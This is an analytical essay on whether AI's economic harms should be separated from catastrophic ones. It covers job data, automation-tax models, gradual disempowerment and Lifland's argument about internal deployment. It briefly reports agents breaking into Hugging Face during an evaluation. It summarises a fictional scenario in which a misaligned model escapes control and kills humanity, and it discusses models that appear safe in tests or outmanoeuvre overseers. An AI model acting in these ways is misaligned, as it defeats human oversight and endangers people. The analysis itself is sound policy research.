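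Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, separates the harms by kind rather than by date. His essay "The Adolescence of Technology" was published on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and lists what could go wrong, with economic disruption as a separate item after autonomous AI, destructive misuse and the seizure of power. He argues that even a peaceful country of this kind could cause mass unemployment or extreme concentration of wealth.

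The distinction becomes a policy proposal later in 2026, when Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calls for mandatory outside testing of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's release only if it posed unacceptable risks in one of these four areas. A model that passed all four tests could be released even if it threatened a million jobs. For job losses, Amodei proposes better statistics, wage insurance, incentives to retain staff, training grants and, if the demand for labour falls permanently, long-term income support.

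Amodei thinks catastrophe is already a risk. He writes that the cyber risk has arrived with Anthropic's Mythos model and that biological risks may soon follow. He also thinks AI could cause larger and more lasting job losses than earlier technologies did, because it replaces human thinking so broadly. In his view, both harms are growing at the same time, and they differ more in which institutions they need than in when they occur.

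Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, is more pessimistic but makes a similar concession. He considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate for superintelligence, but accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, leaving mainly the economic and social effects. Some other problems remain, however, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. His remark supports quickly releasing a well-protected model that the company hosts, but gives little support for releasing open weights, because users can remove the safeguards.

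### What has happened to jobs so far?

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study by three Stanford economists, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), updated in August. They use records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time American workers a month, from January 2021 to June 2026, at firms that stayed in the data throughout. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, measured by GPT-4-based ratings of how far a language model could take over each job's tasks. Then they compare employment across the groups since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

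They find no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would now employ 110 young people for every 100 in 2022, instead of 89, a shortfall of 19%. The same calculation gave 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

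Firms have mostly hired fewer of these young workers rather than dismissing them. Departures from exposed jobs fell, but hiring fell further. Base pay has barely changed. The decline in employment is concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. Across occupations, each additional standard deviation of this automating use was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower for the youngest group. Use that helps workers was associated with slightly faster employment growth for those over 40.

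The timing and the pattern point towards AI, but exposed occupations differ from others in many ways. Remote work is one rival explanation, because many of the jobs a chatbot can help with can also be done from home, and firms may be reluctant to hire beginners they can't easily train in person. Higher interest rates could have had a similar effect by cutting investment in industries that employ many graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test these explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations while allowing for each factor. The table shows the results for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms that have been in the data since 2018. A gap smaller than about twice its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, could be due to chance.

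| Factor allowed for | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 | 4.0 |
| Remote work, as measured by Lambert and Schindler | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| Interest rates, remote work and degrees together | −8.0 | 5.7 |

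As measured here, remote work explains only a small part of the gap. Education explains about half, and the rest could be due to chance. In the larger set of firms observed since 2021, allowing for education reduces the gap even more, from 19.3 points to 5.9. The market for new graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. Alternatively, AI may be best at the formal, written knowledge that universities teach, in which case allowing for education hides part of AI's effect on these workers.

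There are other reasons to be cautious about attributing the pattern to AI. Exposed and unexposed jobs were already diverging during the pandemic, although the gap was back to about its earlier level by November 2022. The ADP sample over-represents large firms and exposed occupations, and national surveys show a weaker version of the same pattern. A general hiring slowdown also hurts people looking for a first job more than people who already have one, so the contrast between young and old workers doesn't by itself prove that AI is responsible. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that researchers have found similar effects on young workers' hiring in the United States and Britain, but it dates them from 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last weeks of the year.

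AI probably accounts for some of the gap, but these data can't establish how much. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not causal. The absence of widespread losses supports the argument for early release, because it suggests that disruption has so far been slow enough to observe and respond to. The concentration among beginners is less reassuring, because a government can hardly identify a graduate whom nobody hired, though it can identify a clerk who was dismissed.

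### Would a later release protect workers?

The gap grew by 4 percentage points in the 11 months to June 2026. If AI caused the whole gap, and it had stopped growing for six months because every developer held back every new model for that long, it would now be about 2 points smaller. This estimate overstates the effect of a delay, because firms would have kept adopting the models they already had.

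Individual use of AI has spread quickly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of American workers use it. But trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a company around one, and OpenAI calls the gap between how most people use AI and what it can already do "immense". A firm that spends 2027 automating its customer service may be using a model from 2025. Holding back Heron wouldn't protect that firm's staff, and a delay by one developer would protect workers even less if rivals sold something nearly as good.

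*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why automation can be slow even if it eventually covers almost every task. In its model, firms need data to automate tasks, and they get that data through production. Automation advances steadily at first, at a speed that depends on the data firms already have. After machines take over about 95% of tasks, progress slows further, and the share left to people shrinks by a power law, so its percentage rate of decline keeps falling. Under these assumptions, the stock of usable data limits the pace of automation more than the release date of the newest AI model does.

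Slow adoption therefore weakens the case for delaying release to protect jobs, and supports the claim that society has time to adapt. But both conclusions could be wrong for a model that can start work at a company as a new employee would, with little reorganisation. The release date would then matter much more. Amodei's forecast that AI will change the economy faster than any earlier technology depends largely on whether such models arrive.

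### The case for gradual automation

Some economists argue for slowing automation. Lehr and Restrepo model an economy of "islands", each representing a type of job. A new technology arrives on some islands and gradually becomes cheaper, pushing down wages there. Workers can leave, but only slowly. Lehr and Restrepo set the rate at 2.7% of affected workers a year to match what happened with routine jobs in the United States after 1985.

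They then ask how heavily a government should tax the technology. For one affected group, and leaving out the effect on everyone else's wages, their formula amounts to

best tax rate = (the group's total pay ÷ spending on the technology) × (extra social value of a dollar to that group) × (how strongly the technology lowers its wages).

As workers leave the affected jobs, total pay in those jobs shrinks and the tax falls towards zero. For routine jobs, the tax starts at 7–16%, depending on how well workers can save and share risks, though the paper's introduction gives a narrower range of 7.5–10%. Without the tax, the affected workers lose the equivalent of 1–3% of their lifetime consumption, while everyone else gains 8%. The tax improves the affected workers' result by 2–4 percentage points, enough to turn their loss into a gain, and reduces everyone else's gain by 1–2 points.

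Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue in *Inefficient Automation* that governments should slow automation even if they place no value on equality. A displaced worker's income falls and later partly recovers, but she often can't borrow to get through the bad years. Firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate, so they impose the largest losses when workers are least able to bear them.

In Beraja and Zorzi's model, the best policy slows automation so that it takes 22 years, rather than 16, to get halfway to its final level. A tax on automation starts at about 5%, rises to 6.5–7% over ten years and then fades away. Workers in automated jobs gain 0.80% in lifetime consumption, other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%. An abstract of a different version of *Inefficient Automation* gives 4%, twenty times as much, so the size of the gain evidently depends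 heavily on modelling choices. The gain remains positive under several changes to the assumptions, and it is larger if wages diverge faster than they did in the past, as many people expect with AI.

Competition may also push automation too far. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a firm that replaces a worker saves money, but the worker then spends less, and other firms lose most of those sales. Suppose a job pays $100, an AI system does it for $60, and the worker's reduced spending costs the industry $50 in sales, split equally among ten firms. The firm that automates saves $40 and loses $5 in sales, so it gains $35, but the industry as a whole loses $10. Every firm has the same incentive, so they all automate and end up worse off. The severity of the problem depends on how much spending disappears overall, since the firms' owners will spend some of the savings.

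None of this shows that developers should release models later. Lehr and Restrepo distinguish taxing a technology from slowing its progress. A small tax discourages only the uses that were barely worthwhile, so the economy loses very little, and the government collects revenue it can share out. Slower progress makes every use more expensive, including the most valuable ones, and raises no revenue. In their model, if the technology for automating routine jobs had advanced 50% more slowly, overall welfare would have been 0.42% lower, even with no tax in place.

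Delaying Heron is more like slowing progress than like imposing a tax. A tax can also vary by occupation. In Lehr and Restrepo's most cautious version, the ideal tax is 4.5% for technology that replaces clerks in 1996 and 6.1% for technology that replaces production workers. But a developer that delays a general-purpose model withholds it from both a hospital that wants to help its nurses and a call centre that wants to dismiss its staff.

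In the versions of the model where workers can save, however, the best policy keeps the technology out almost entirely for the first four or five years. Lehr and Restrepo compare this to announcing the technology in advance and promising to introduce it gradually. Workers use the time to save and change jobs, and the economy gives up little because the technology is not yet very useful. An announced delay therefore helps workers more than a secret one of the same length. But frontier models are useful as soon as they come out, and developers delay them by weeks or months. At 2.7% a year, little more than 1% of the affected workers would move to other jobs during a six-month delay.

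If automation followed a simple half-life curve, Beraja and Zorzi's 16-year half-life would bring it 35% of the way to its final level after ten years, and their 22-year half-life would bring it 27% of the way. Starting six months later on the faster path would reduce the 35% to 34%. To reduce it to 27%, every developer would have to delay at once by about two years and nine months.

Both models also treat people already in the affected jobs as the main losers, which fits the latest evidence poorly. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, new workers start their careers elsewhere. In the ADP data, older workers have kept their jobs while young people have struggled to get hired. Slower automation would give students more time to choose other careers, but the estimated gains come mostly from protecting people in mid-career, who so far seem to need that protection least.

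### Paying workers instead

Lehr and Restrepo find that a government would have no reason to tax the technology if it could identify everyone who lost out and pay them directly. It could let firms automate at full speed and share out the proceeds. This is the strongest economic support for quick release, because the loss is then a matter of distribution, which a developer's release schedule is badly suited to fixing.

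Targeted payments are difficult in practice. The United States has run Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offers workers displaced by imports longer unemployment benefits, retraining subsidies and wage insurance. Officials have to certify that trade caused each job loss, which is slow and subjective. Lehr and Restrepo cite research finding that payments from the programme rose by less than one cent for every dollar of income that workers lost to trade. Proving that AI caused a job loss would probably be harder, and graduates who were never hired would have no job loss to certify.

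Beraja and Zorzi estimate what it would cost to replace their slowdown with wage supplements. The average worker in an automated job would need $19,116 over the whole transition, in present value, compared with average earnings of about $65,000 a year. Paying that to every such worker, in a workforce the size of America's in 1980, would cost roughly $1.1 trillion. The trade programme's budget in 2022 was $551 million, or $27.6 billion if it continued indefinitely. The sum per worker is modest, but the total is large because more than half the workforce in the model holds a job that firms can automate.

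Supporting everyone on a low income avoids the need to prove that automation harmed them, but much of the money goes to people it didn't affect. Lehr and Restrepo find that the best response to a disruption raises income tax rates by only about 1 percentage point to pay for a stronger safety net, and leaves the ideal tax on technology almost unchanged. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* examines what workers would vote for. In the long run they would tax capital more heavily than labour to fund a partial basic income, but during the transition they would choose lower capital taxes and smaller payments. That policy raises their welfare by only 0.7%.

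Retraining addresses the cause of the loss, which is that people can't easily move to other work. But Beraja and Zorzi note that its record is mixed, and with AI nobody can be sure which occupations will still be safe when a course ends. Retraining is a better investment when change is slow, so it is one remedy that a long, announced delay would help.

Amodei's measures would help different workers. Wage insurance pays people who have to accept a lower-paid job, so it suits experienced workers whom AI displaces. An incentive to avoid layoffs also protects people who have jobs, but it could make firms even more cautious about hiring beginners. Making all workers cheaper to employ would help beginners too. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculate that the United States could raise employment by cutting taxes on labour, or by taxing automation while lowering other taxes on capital. Either would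 raise employment much more than the across-the-board cuts in capital taxes between 2000 and 2018.

All these remedies depend on legislators, not developers. Amodei observes that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI can go from a toy to his "country of geniuses" in the same time. A company that releases Heron because society can compensate the losers is relying on a payment that nobody has agreed to make. Delaying Heron for a few months wouldn't secure that payment either, unless a government had already drafted the scheme and needed only time to start it.

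## Why do critics object to separating economic from catastrophic harm?

The case for quickly releasing models that only disrupt work depends on the damage staying economic and society keeping the means to repair it. Some critics argue that enough automation could itself lead to catastrophe. Others accept that the two harms differ but think selling today's models makes a later catastrophe more likely, because the sales pay for stronger models, customers come to depend on AI, and lost jobs and concentrated wealth may weaken governments. A third group sees talk of catastrophe as a distraction from present harms, which it thinks deserve the attention.

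### Can automation by itself end in catastrophe?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any AI system rebelling or suddenly becoming more capable. They think economies and governments serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because these institutions can't function without people. Pay for work has made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Firms therefore have to attract workers and please customers, and most customers have money because they work.

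If AI became better and cheaper than people at nearly all mental work, each firm would replace its staff to avoid being undercut by rivals. As wages shrank, ordinary people would control less of the spending, and firms would have less reason to make what those people need. The economy might still grow quickly. In the milder outcome, people would live comfortably on dividends or state payments but have little say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until some people couldn't afford necessities.

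Governments could similarly lose their reasons to serve people. If a state taxes all income at the same rate and wages are 60% of income, workers supply 60% of its revenue, so it has good reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If wages fall to 10% of income, it would lose much less revenue by neglecting them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to ones that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. AI could also take over the work of police and soldiers, who can now refuse orders.

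Culture has had a similar safeguard, because a community that adopts a very destructive ideology tends to fail, and the ideology usually disappears with it. If AI systems could spread ideas without needing healthy human communities, that safeguard would no longer apply. The rough notes *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* call this a great point.

Kulveit and colleagues think these changes would reinforce each other. Companies that grow rich from AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, and favourable laws make them richer. By the time people want to reverse the process, they may have lost much of the economic and political power they would need. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call the loss effectively irreversible, although no single step has to be irreversible.

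The argument poses a problem for any policy that holds back only models above a danger threshold. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the loss could occur even if every model stayed below the threshold, because no single release causes it.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) names the distinction behind this debate, between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is that an abrupt, large-scale event wipes out humanity or permanently cripples its prospects. An accumulative risk is that smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

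Her example is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and countries that no longer trust each other go to war. A society without the earlier damage might have survived the same attack.

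Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a visible collapse, whereas the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe could continue through an economic boom. The two risks therefore require different precautions. Safeguards against cyber misuse would make the event that triggers the collapse less likely, but they would do little to stop firms and governments from gradually ceasing to need people.

Neither paper estimates how likely its scenario is. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed. The pandemic is mixed evidence, though, because it shows how fast a shock can spread, but most economies recovered from it.

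The best reply to both accounts is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the accounts include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the process. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers demanded protective rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects outcomes to differ between countries. The European Union's social protections may help it absorb job losses, and the Chinese government can control deployment more tightly, so disempowerment is less likely to be worldwide.

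This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped police to make protest harder. They also warn that countries that limit AI to protect their citizens' influence may fall behind economically if others don't do the same. Resistance could also be dangerous, since Jedlička thinks some of the most consequential disruptions may come from how societies react to the expectation of advanced AI.

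Another reply is that trustworthy AI would warn people in time. If every system faithfully served its user, voters could ask where a policy was leading and oppose it. Kulveit and colleagues think this is not enough, because each system can do what its user asks while society as a whole drifts. For example, an AI adviser might correctly warn a company that universal automation will ruin everyone, and still correctly advise it to automate because it can't stop its rivals from automating. The company would need an enforceable agreement with its rivals, which a better forecast doesn't provide.

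Losing influence also might not be a catastrophe. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett pointed out that the aristocracy lost relative power through the industrial revolution, which people generally don't consider bad. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, in an economy that still needed human workers. Kulveit and colleagues cite the same history as a warning that owning capital may not preserve anyone's power when technology changes quickly.

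Current employment figures can't settle this dispute. In one simplified scenario from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise and then collapse before automation is complete, so a healthy job market now is consistent with both their view and their critics'. That also makes their hypothesis hard to refute. They suggest more direct measures, such as the share of GDP that goes to AI and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. If those measures stayed low while AI became much more capable, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

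### Today's products pay for tomorrow's models

Some critics argue that encouraging the economic use of AI inevitably brings dangerous systems closer. Even if automation itself never became catastrophic, the revenue from it could fund a system that did. A developer that sells Heron to call centres can spend the money on chips and researchers for Heron's successor. Economically useful abilities also overlap with dangerous ones. A model that can write and repair software well enough to replace a programmer can probably also find flaws in a hospital's network.

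To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Heron earns $1 billion a month and its developer spends 40% of that on training a successor, which costs $8 billion in total. Six months of sales would then pay for $2.4 billion, or 30% of the cost. If the developer had no other source of money, releasing Heron six months later would postpone that part of the budget.

But developers can also raise money from investors, who care about expected sales over many years. A six-month delay barely changes those expectations, whereas a permanent restriction on selling Heron might change them a lot. The revenue argument therefore supports limiting how much money AI makes more strongly than it supports releasing each model a little later.

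A supporter of early release can also reply that revenue pays for security and testing, and that customers turned away by a careful developer may buy from a careless one. The objection also applies to every profitable AI product, including one that only reads X-rays. This suggests regulating what the developer does with the money. A government could let a company sell Heron freely but stop it from training Heron's successor until its security was good enough.

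Kulveit and colleagues suggest progressive taxes on AI-generated revenue, to redistribute income and pay for human participation in important sectors. Such a tax would also leave developers less to reinvest, so it would address both economic and catastrophic harm. It would be politically difficult, because AI companies already have an incentive to oppose some regulation to protect future profits, and larger revenues increase both that incentive and the money they can spend on opposition.

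### Could society still slow down once it depended on AI?

OpenAI expects access to advanced AI to become "a foundational utility", comparable to electricity, clean water or food. That goal is attractive for a supplier, but a utility is hard to switch off. If evidence of danger appeared in 2030, hospitals and banks might be unable to stop using AI because they no longer employed anyone who could do the work without it.

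Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could begin before the technology is ready. Once people expect AI to take over a task, workers have less reason to learn it and firms less reason to teach it. The shortage of skilled people then makes automation more necessary. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies to try harder to evade a limit on AI the more value it makes them give up. A pause that costs little now might therefore be very expensive, and widely evaded, a few years later.

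Jedlička adds that large systems can become hard to change because of sunk costs, established routines and the need for everyone to change together. He imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of workers, suppliers and owners whose incomes depend on the industry's growth. These people might believe the dangers were real and still vote against a slowdown that would put them out of work.

The best answer is that developers can stop building new models without withdrawing the ones people already use. A bank that relies on Heron can keep using it while the developer suspends work on its successor. OpenAI's 11-day training stop in September 2026 was much less disruptive than shutting down a product that millions of people need would have been.

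This answer works less well when the danger lies in a model people already use, perhaps because testers have found a way around its safeguards, or when customers need continual upgrades, for example to protect their networks from attackers who have newer models. A recall or a pause would then harm customers who depend on the model or its upgrades.

Jedlička's own example of the railways suggests that such systems are hard to change but not permanent. The United States had more than twenty incompatible track gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped to replace them with a single standard. Governments could make a change away from AI less disruptive by requiring hospitals to practise working without it, much as they prepare for power cuts. That would preserve the option of a slowdown without delaying Heron.

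### Would damaged institutions manage the later risks?

Critics also argue that economic harm could weaken the governments that have to deal with dangerous AI. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, basic income falls short because of political constraints and because companies resist the taxes needed to fund it, while the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth. A government in that position would have to decide whether to allow a dangerous training run. Its voters might not trust it, and the developer might be rich enough to influence the decision. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its wealth to shape policy and public attitudes.

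Critics also question the usual remedy of taxing AI and supporting the people it displaces. If most citizens lived on state payments, the government would no longer need their work. Redistribution would solve an economic problem by making people rely even more on the government to treat them well. This is a serious worry, but payments alone don't remove political power. Many pensioners live mainly on state payments and are influential voters. It is unclear whether people living on state payments would still have that influence if hardly anyone worked.

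The best reply to the general objection is that mass unemployment would take time to damage institutions, and nothing on that scale has happened yet. If Amodei is right that the cyber risk has already arrived and that biological risks may soon follow, governments will face them with roughly the institutions they have now. The objection is much stronger for dangers that arrive after years of widespread job losses.

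Economic harm could also lead to tighter control of AI. Displaced workers vote, and many of those affected now are skilled professionals who may be better able to organise than earlier groups. Jedlička notes that whom the public blames for layoffs matters more politically than whether AI caused them. Public anger might produce competent oversight, a badly designed ban or a government that distrusts all experts. The outcome is hard to predict, so the prospect of public anger only weakly supports either early or late release.

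A fairly small number of evaluators and officials do much of the work of overseeing frontier models. Legislators can fund them whatever happens to employment, and anyone who expects politics to deteriorate has good reason to want that funding soon, as a precaution.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

Some critics don't think catastrophe deserves a central place in the discussion. In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which the article *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. An opinion piece in *Scientific American* accused corporate AI labs of misdirecting regulators towards "imaginary scenarios". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) includes this objection, the Distraction Argument, among the three its authors believe are most popular.

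It is plausible that attention to catastrophic risks from AI distracts from its present harms. People and governments have limited attention, and they tend to worry about what others are worrying about. A company may also prefer that legislators debate a hypothetical superintelligence rather than examine the biased or unreliable product it sells now. But attention to catastrophic risks might instead come at the expense of unrelated subjects, or even increase interest in AI's other dangers.

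Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited everyone through the survey platform Prolific, balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and let nobody take part twice.

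Participants in the three main groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated statements about whether AI could cause each kind of outcome, how likely it was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

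The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings in the following table should have fallen. The adjusted P-values account for the number of hypotheses tested, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as evidence that a change is not due to chance.

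| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1–5 scale | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1–5 scale | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1–10 scale | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 scale | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 scale | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1–10 scale | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
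| Impact, 1–10 scale | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one rating fell, and the drop narrowly missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance. That rating didn't fall again in the larger third experiment, where the reported figures make a drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. The clearest change in the table is an increase in concern about immediate harms. Participants also generally thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

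These results are good evidence against the simple claim that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about the effects of months of news coverage, because participants read only five headlines. Participants also didn't have to choose between the dangers, so they could rate both highly. They rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about equally, which is surprising if they were thinking of human extinction. The ten-point scale may have been a poor measure of the size of a harm.

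Governments have to choose how much time and staff to give each kind of harm. A parliamentary committee that spends a morning on bioweapons can't spend it on hiring software, and an agency that fills a vacancy with a virologist can't give that post to an economist. A minister may also follow lobbyists or officials more closely than public opinion, so budgets and bills could change considerably even if survey answers stayed the same.

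Events in 2023 don't clearly show whether warnings about extinction drew attention away from other harms. President Biden's executive order on AI came after months of publicity about extinction, but it also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a larger grant than any it had made to the group in the previous four years. But three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit covered subjects related to existential danger. Nobody knows what governments and donors would have done if the warnings had attracted less attention. A better test would compare the staff, money and legislative time given to each harm over several years.

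### Attempts to join the two agendas

Some researchers think the rivalry rests on a confusing distinction. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that dividing AI research into "near-term" and "long-term" work hides several different disagreements. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, these concern timescale, the capabilities of AI systems, and deeper questions of values and fact. For example, two people who both expect dangerous AI in 2030 might still disagree about whether to accept job losses now because one gives more weight to people who are already suffering, and more research on timelines wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

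Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, propose that the two camps cooperate without first settling such questions. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people agree on what to do but disagree about why. For example, a trade union and a biosecurity researcher might both want developers to disclose what their internal models can do, the union to get warning of job losses and the researcher to get warning of new weapons.

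Stix and Maas wanted such cooperation soon because, as *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) explains, they thought AI policy was still flexible but might become harder to change as institutions settled on their own definitions of the problem. They admitted that their proposal was a stopgap and that it assumed action was urgent. They also warned that an agreement could be too vague to change anything, such as one that developers should "ensure responsible AI development".

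Other proposals start with measures that would help with both kinds of harm. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argues that dealing with present problems, including the military misuse of AI, can also reduce longer-term existential risks. OpenAI recommends that developers and governments measure AI's effects continuously and that society build defences comparable to the cybersecurity industry, whether AI turns out to be a normal technology or something much more disruptive.

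The union and the researcher might disagree once Heron was ready for release. If it passed every test for biological and cyber danger, the researcher could accept a public launch next week, while the union might want to wait until the government had set up wage insurance. Even if they agreed about disclosure, the developer would still have to choose between their positions on release.

The main reply to attempts at a single agenda is that different harms still need different tools, since a biological test can't identify the workers who will lose their jobs and wage insurance can't stop a pathogen. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accepts that job displacement could lead to a gradual loss of control, but concludes that much of the response would have to come after the technology exists, through managing how society adopts it and ensuring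 people's needs are met.

Kasirzadeh also recommends governing the two risks differently, although she wants to connect the two approaches. For decisive risks she favours centralised control similar to nuclear non-proliferation, including international monitoring of advanced AI development. For accumulative risks she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for threats to the whole system. A labour agency might notice rising unemployment and an energy regulator might notice more frequent cyberattacks, but neither alone would recognise the combined danger.

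### Shared causes don't always need shared remedies

Burning coal, for comparison, causes both local air pollution and global warming. A filter that removes soot from a chimney does almost nothing about carbon dioxide, but burning less coal reduces both problems. The common cause is a reason to consider a remedy at the source, though it doesn't prove that such a remedy is better than two separate ones.

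With AI, the filter corresponds to safeguards that stop Heron from helping with weapons but don't change its effect on jobs. Burning less coal corresponds to taxing AI revenue or training new models more slowly. Someone who believes the two harms share a cause still has to show that these broad measures are justified, since they would also delay medical and other benefits.

The causal claims also support different policies. If revenue is the problem, the remedy is to control how developers spend it. If dependence is the problem, hospitals and banks need ways to manage without AI. Preventing gradual disempowerment would require limits on what firms and governments hand over to AI, such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and restrictions on AI systems owning assets. Kulveit and colleagues expect even these limits to be mostly stopgaps. Delaying Heron's public release by three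 months would accomplish very little of this.

Rejecting all of these causal claims would not make Heron safe to release, because it might still help someone attack a power grid. But the claims weaken a common argument for speed, that economic harm is acceptable because it is reversible. Compensation, new rules and elections can reverse economic harm only while governments still have reasons to respond to the people who were harmed. A developer that relies on those remedies needs some evidence that they will still work when people need them.

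## Does withholding a model from the public help if its developer keeps using it?

Delaying Heron's public release protects people from what its users might do with it. But Heron's developer can use it during the delay to build a stronger model. The forecaster Eli Lifland argues in AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) that such delays may therefore do more harm than good. He recommends that developers delay a model's public release only if they also slow its development and internal use.

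### Why the danger may start inside the company

Lifland worries mainly about an AI takeover, either by a misaligned system pursuing goals that no human has or by a system acting for one person or a small group. He describes the same path to both. A company lets its staff use a new model, which helps them build a more capable successor, and then releases the successor. If the successor is able and inclined to take over, it does. Otherwise the company uses it to build the next model, and the cycle repeats.

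Lifland thinks a safety test just before public release would probably come too late to prevent an AI takeover, even one that follows the release, because a successor model's goals depend on the goals of the model that built it. His example is the fictional scenario *AI 2027*. In late 2027, a system called Agent-4 fully automates AI research and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, the leaders of the company and the government defer to Agent-5. One of Agent-5's descendants kills humanity in 2030, years after people lost their chance to prevent it.

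In principle the company could withhold any successor until it was safe. Lifland expects this to fail, because a system that capable might appear safe in tests or outmanoeuvre the people who wanted to hold it back. The company would also face pressure to release such a useful system before a rival offered something similar. Even if the company resisted, the system might escape or somebody might steal its weights.

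A large gap between a developer's internal and public models also causes problems before any takeover. Legislators and the public can't respond to abilities they haven't seen, and a few executives and officials have a tool that nobody else can match. Outside researchers can't study the best models or use them for safety work. The gap also grows faster if AI speeds up research. Suppose a company's staff start using a new model in June and the public gets it in December. At the ordinary pace of research, the company will be six months of progress beyond that model by December. If the model doubles the pace, the company will be ahead by what used to be a year of progress.

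Lifland argues convincingly that internal use is the more important stage to control, but less convincingly that publishing the model would help. A model that can hide its aims from its developer may also hide them from the public, and publication doesn't stop the developer from using the model to build its successor. One reader commented that the argument implies delaying development and internal deployment, as Lifland's subtitle also suggests. Publication lets many more people look for faults and shows everyone how far the technology has come, but this is valuable only if somebody can act on what they learn before the successor is finished.

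Lifland would therefore reverse the usual order for models that can automate nearly all AI research, with companies releasing them publicly before using them for research on new models. He concedes that internal use may help a company assess a model's alignment, but he would prefer that the company use lower-stakes work for this. He adds that a model too dangerous for either kind of use might also be too dangerous to train.

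### What Lifland concedes

Lifland says his recommendation is tentative and could easily change. He suspects that policies which delay only public release do more harm than good, but is "far from confident". One such policy is California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a risk assessment before releasing a frontier model. Another is the proposal to make developers liable for serious harm. Lifland fears that liability would delay public release without affecting internal use, which doesn't directly cause such harm.

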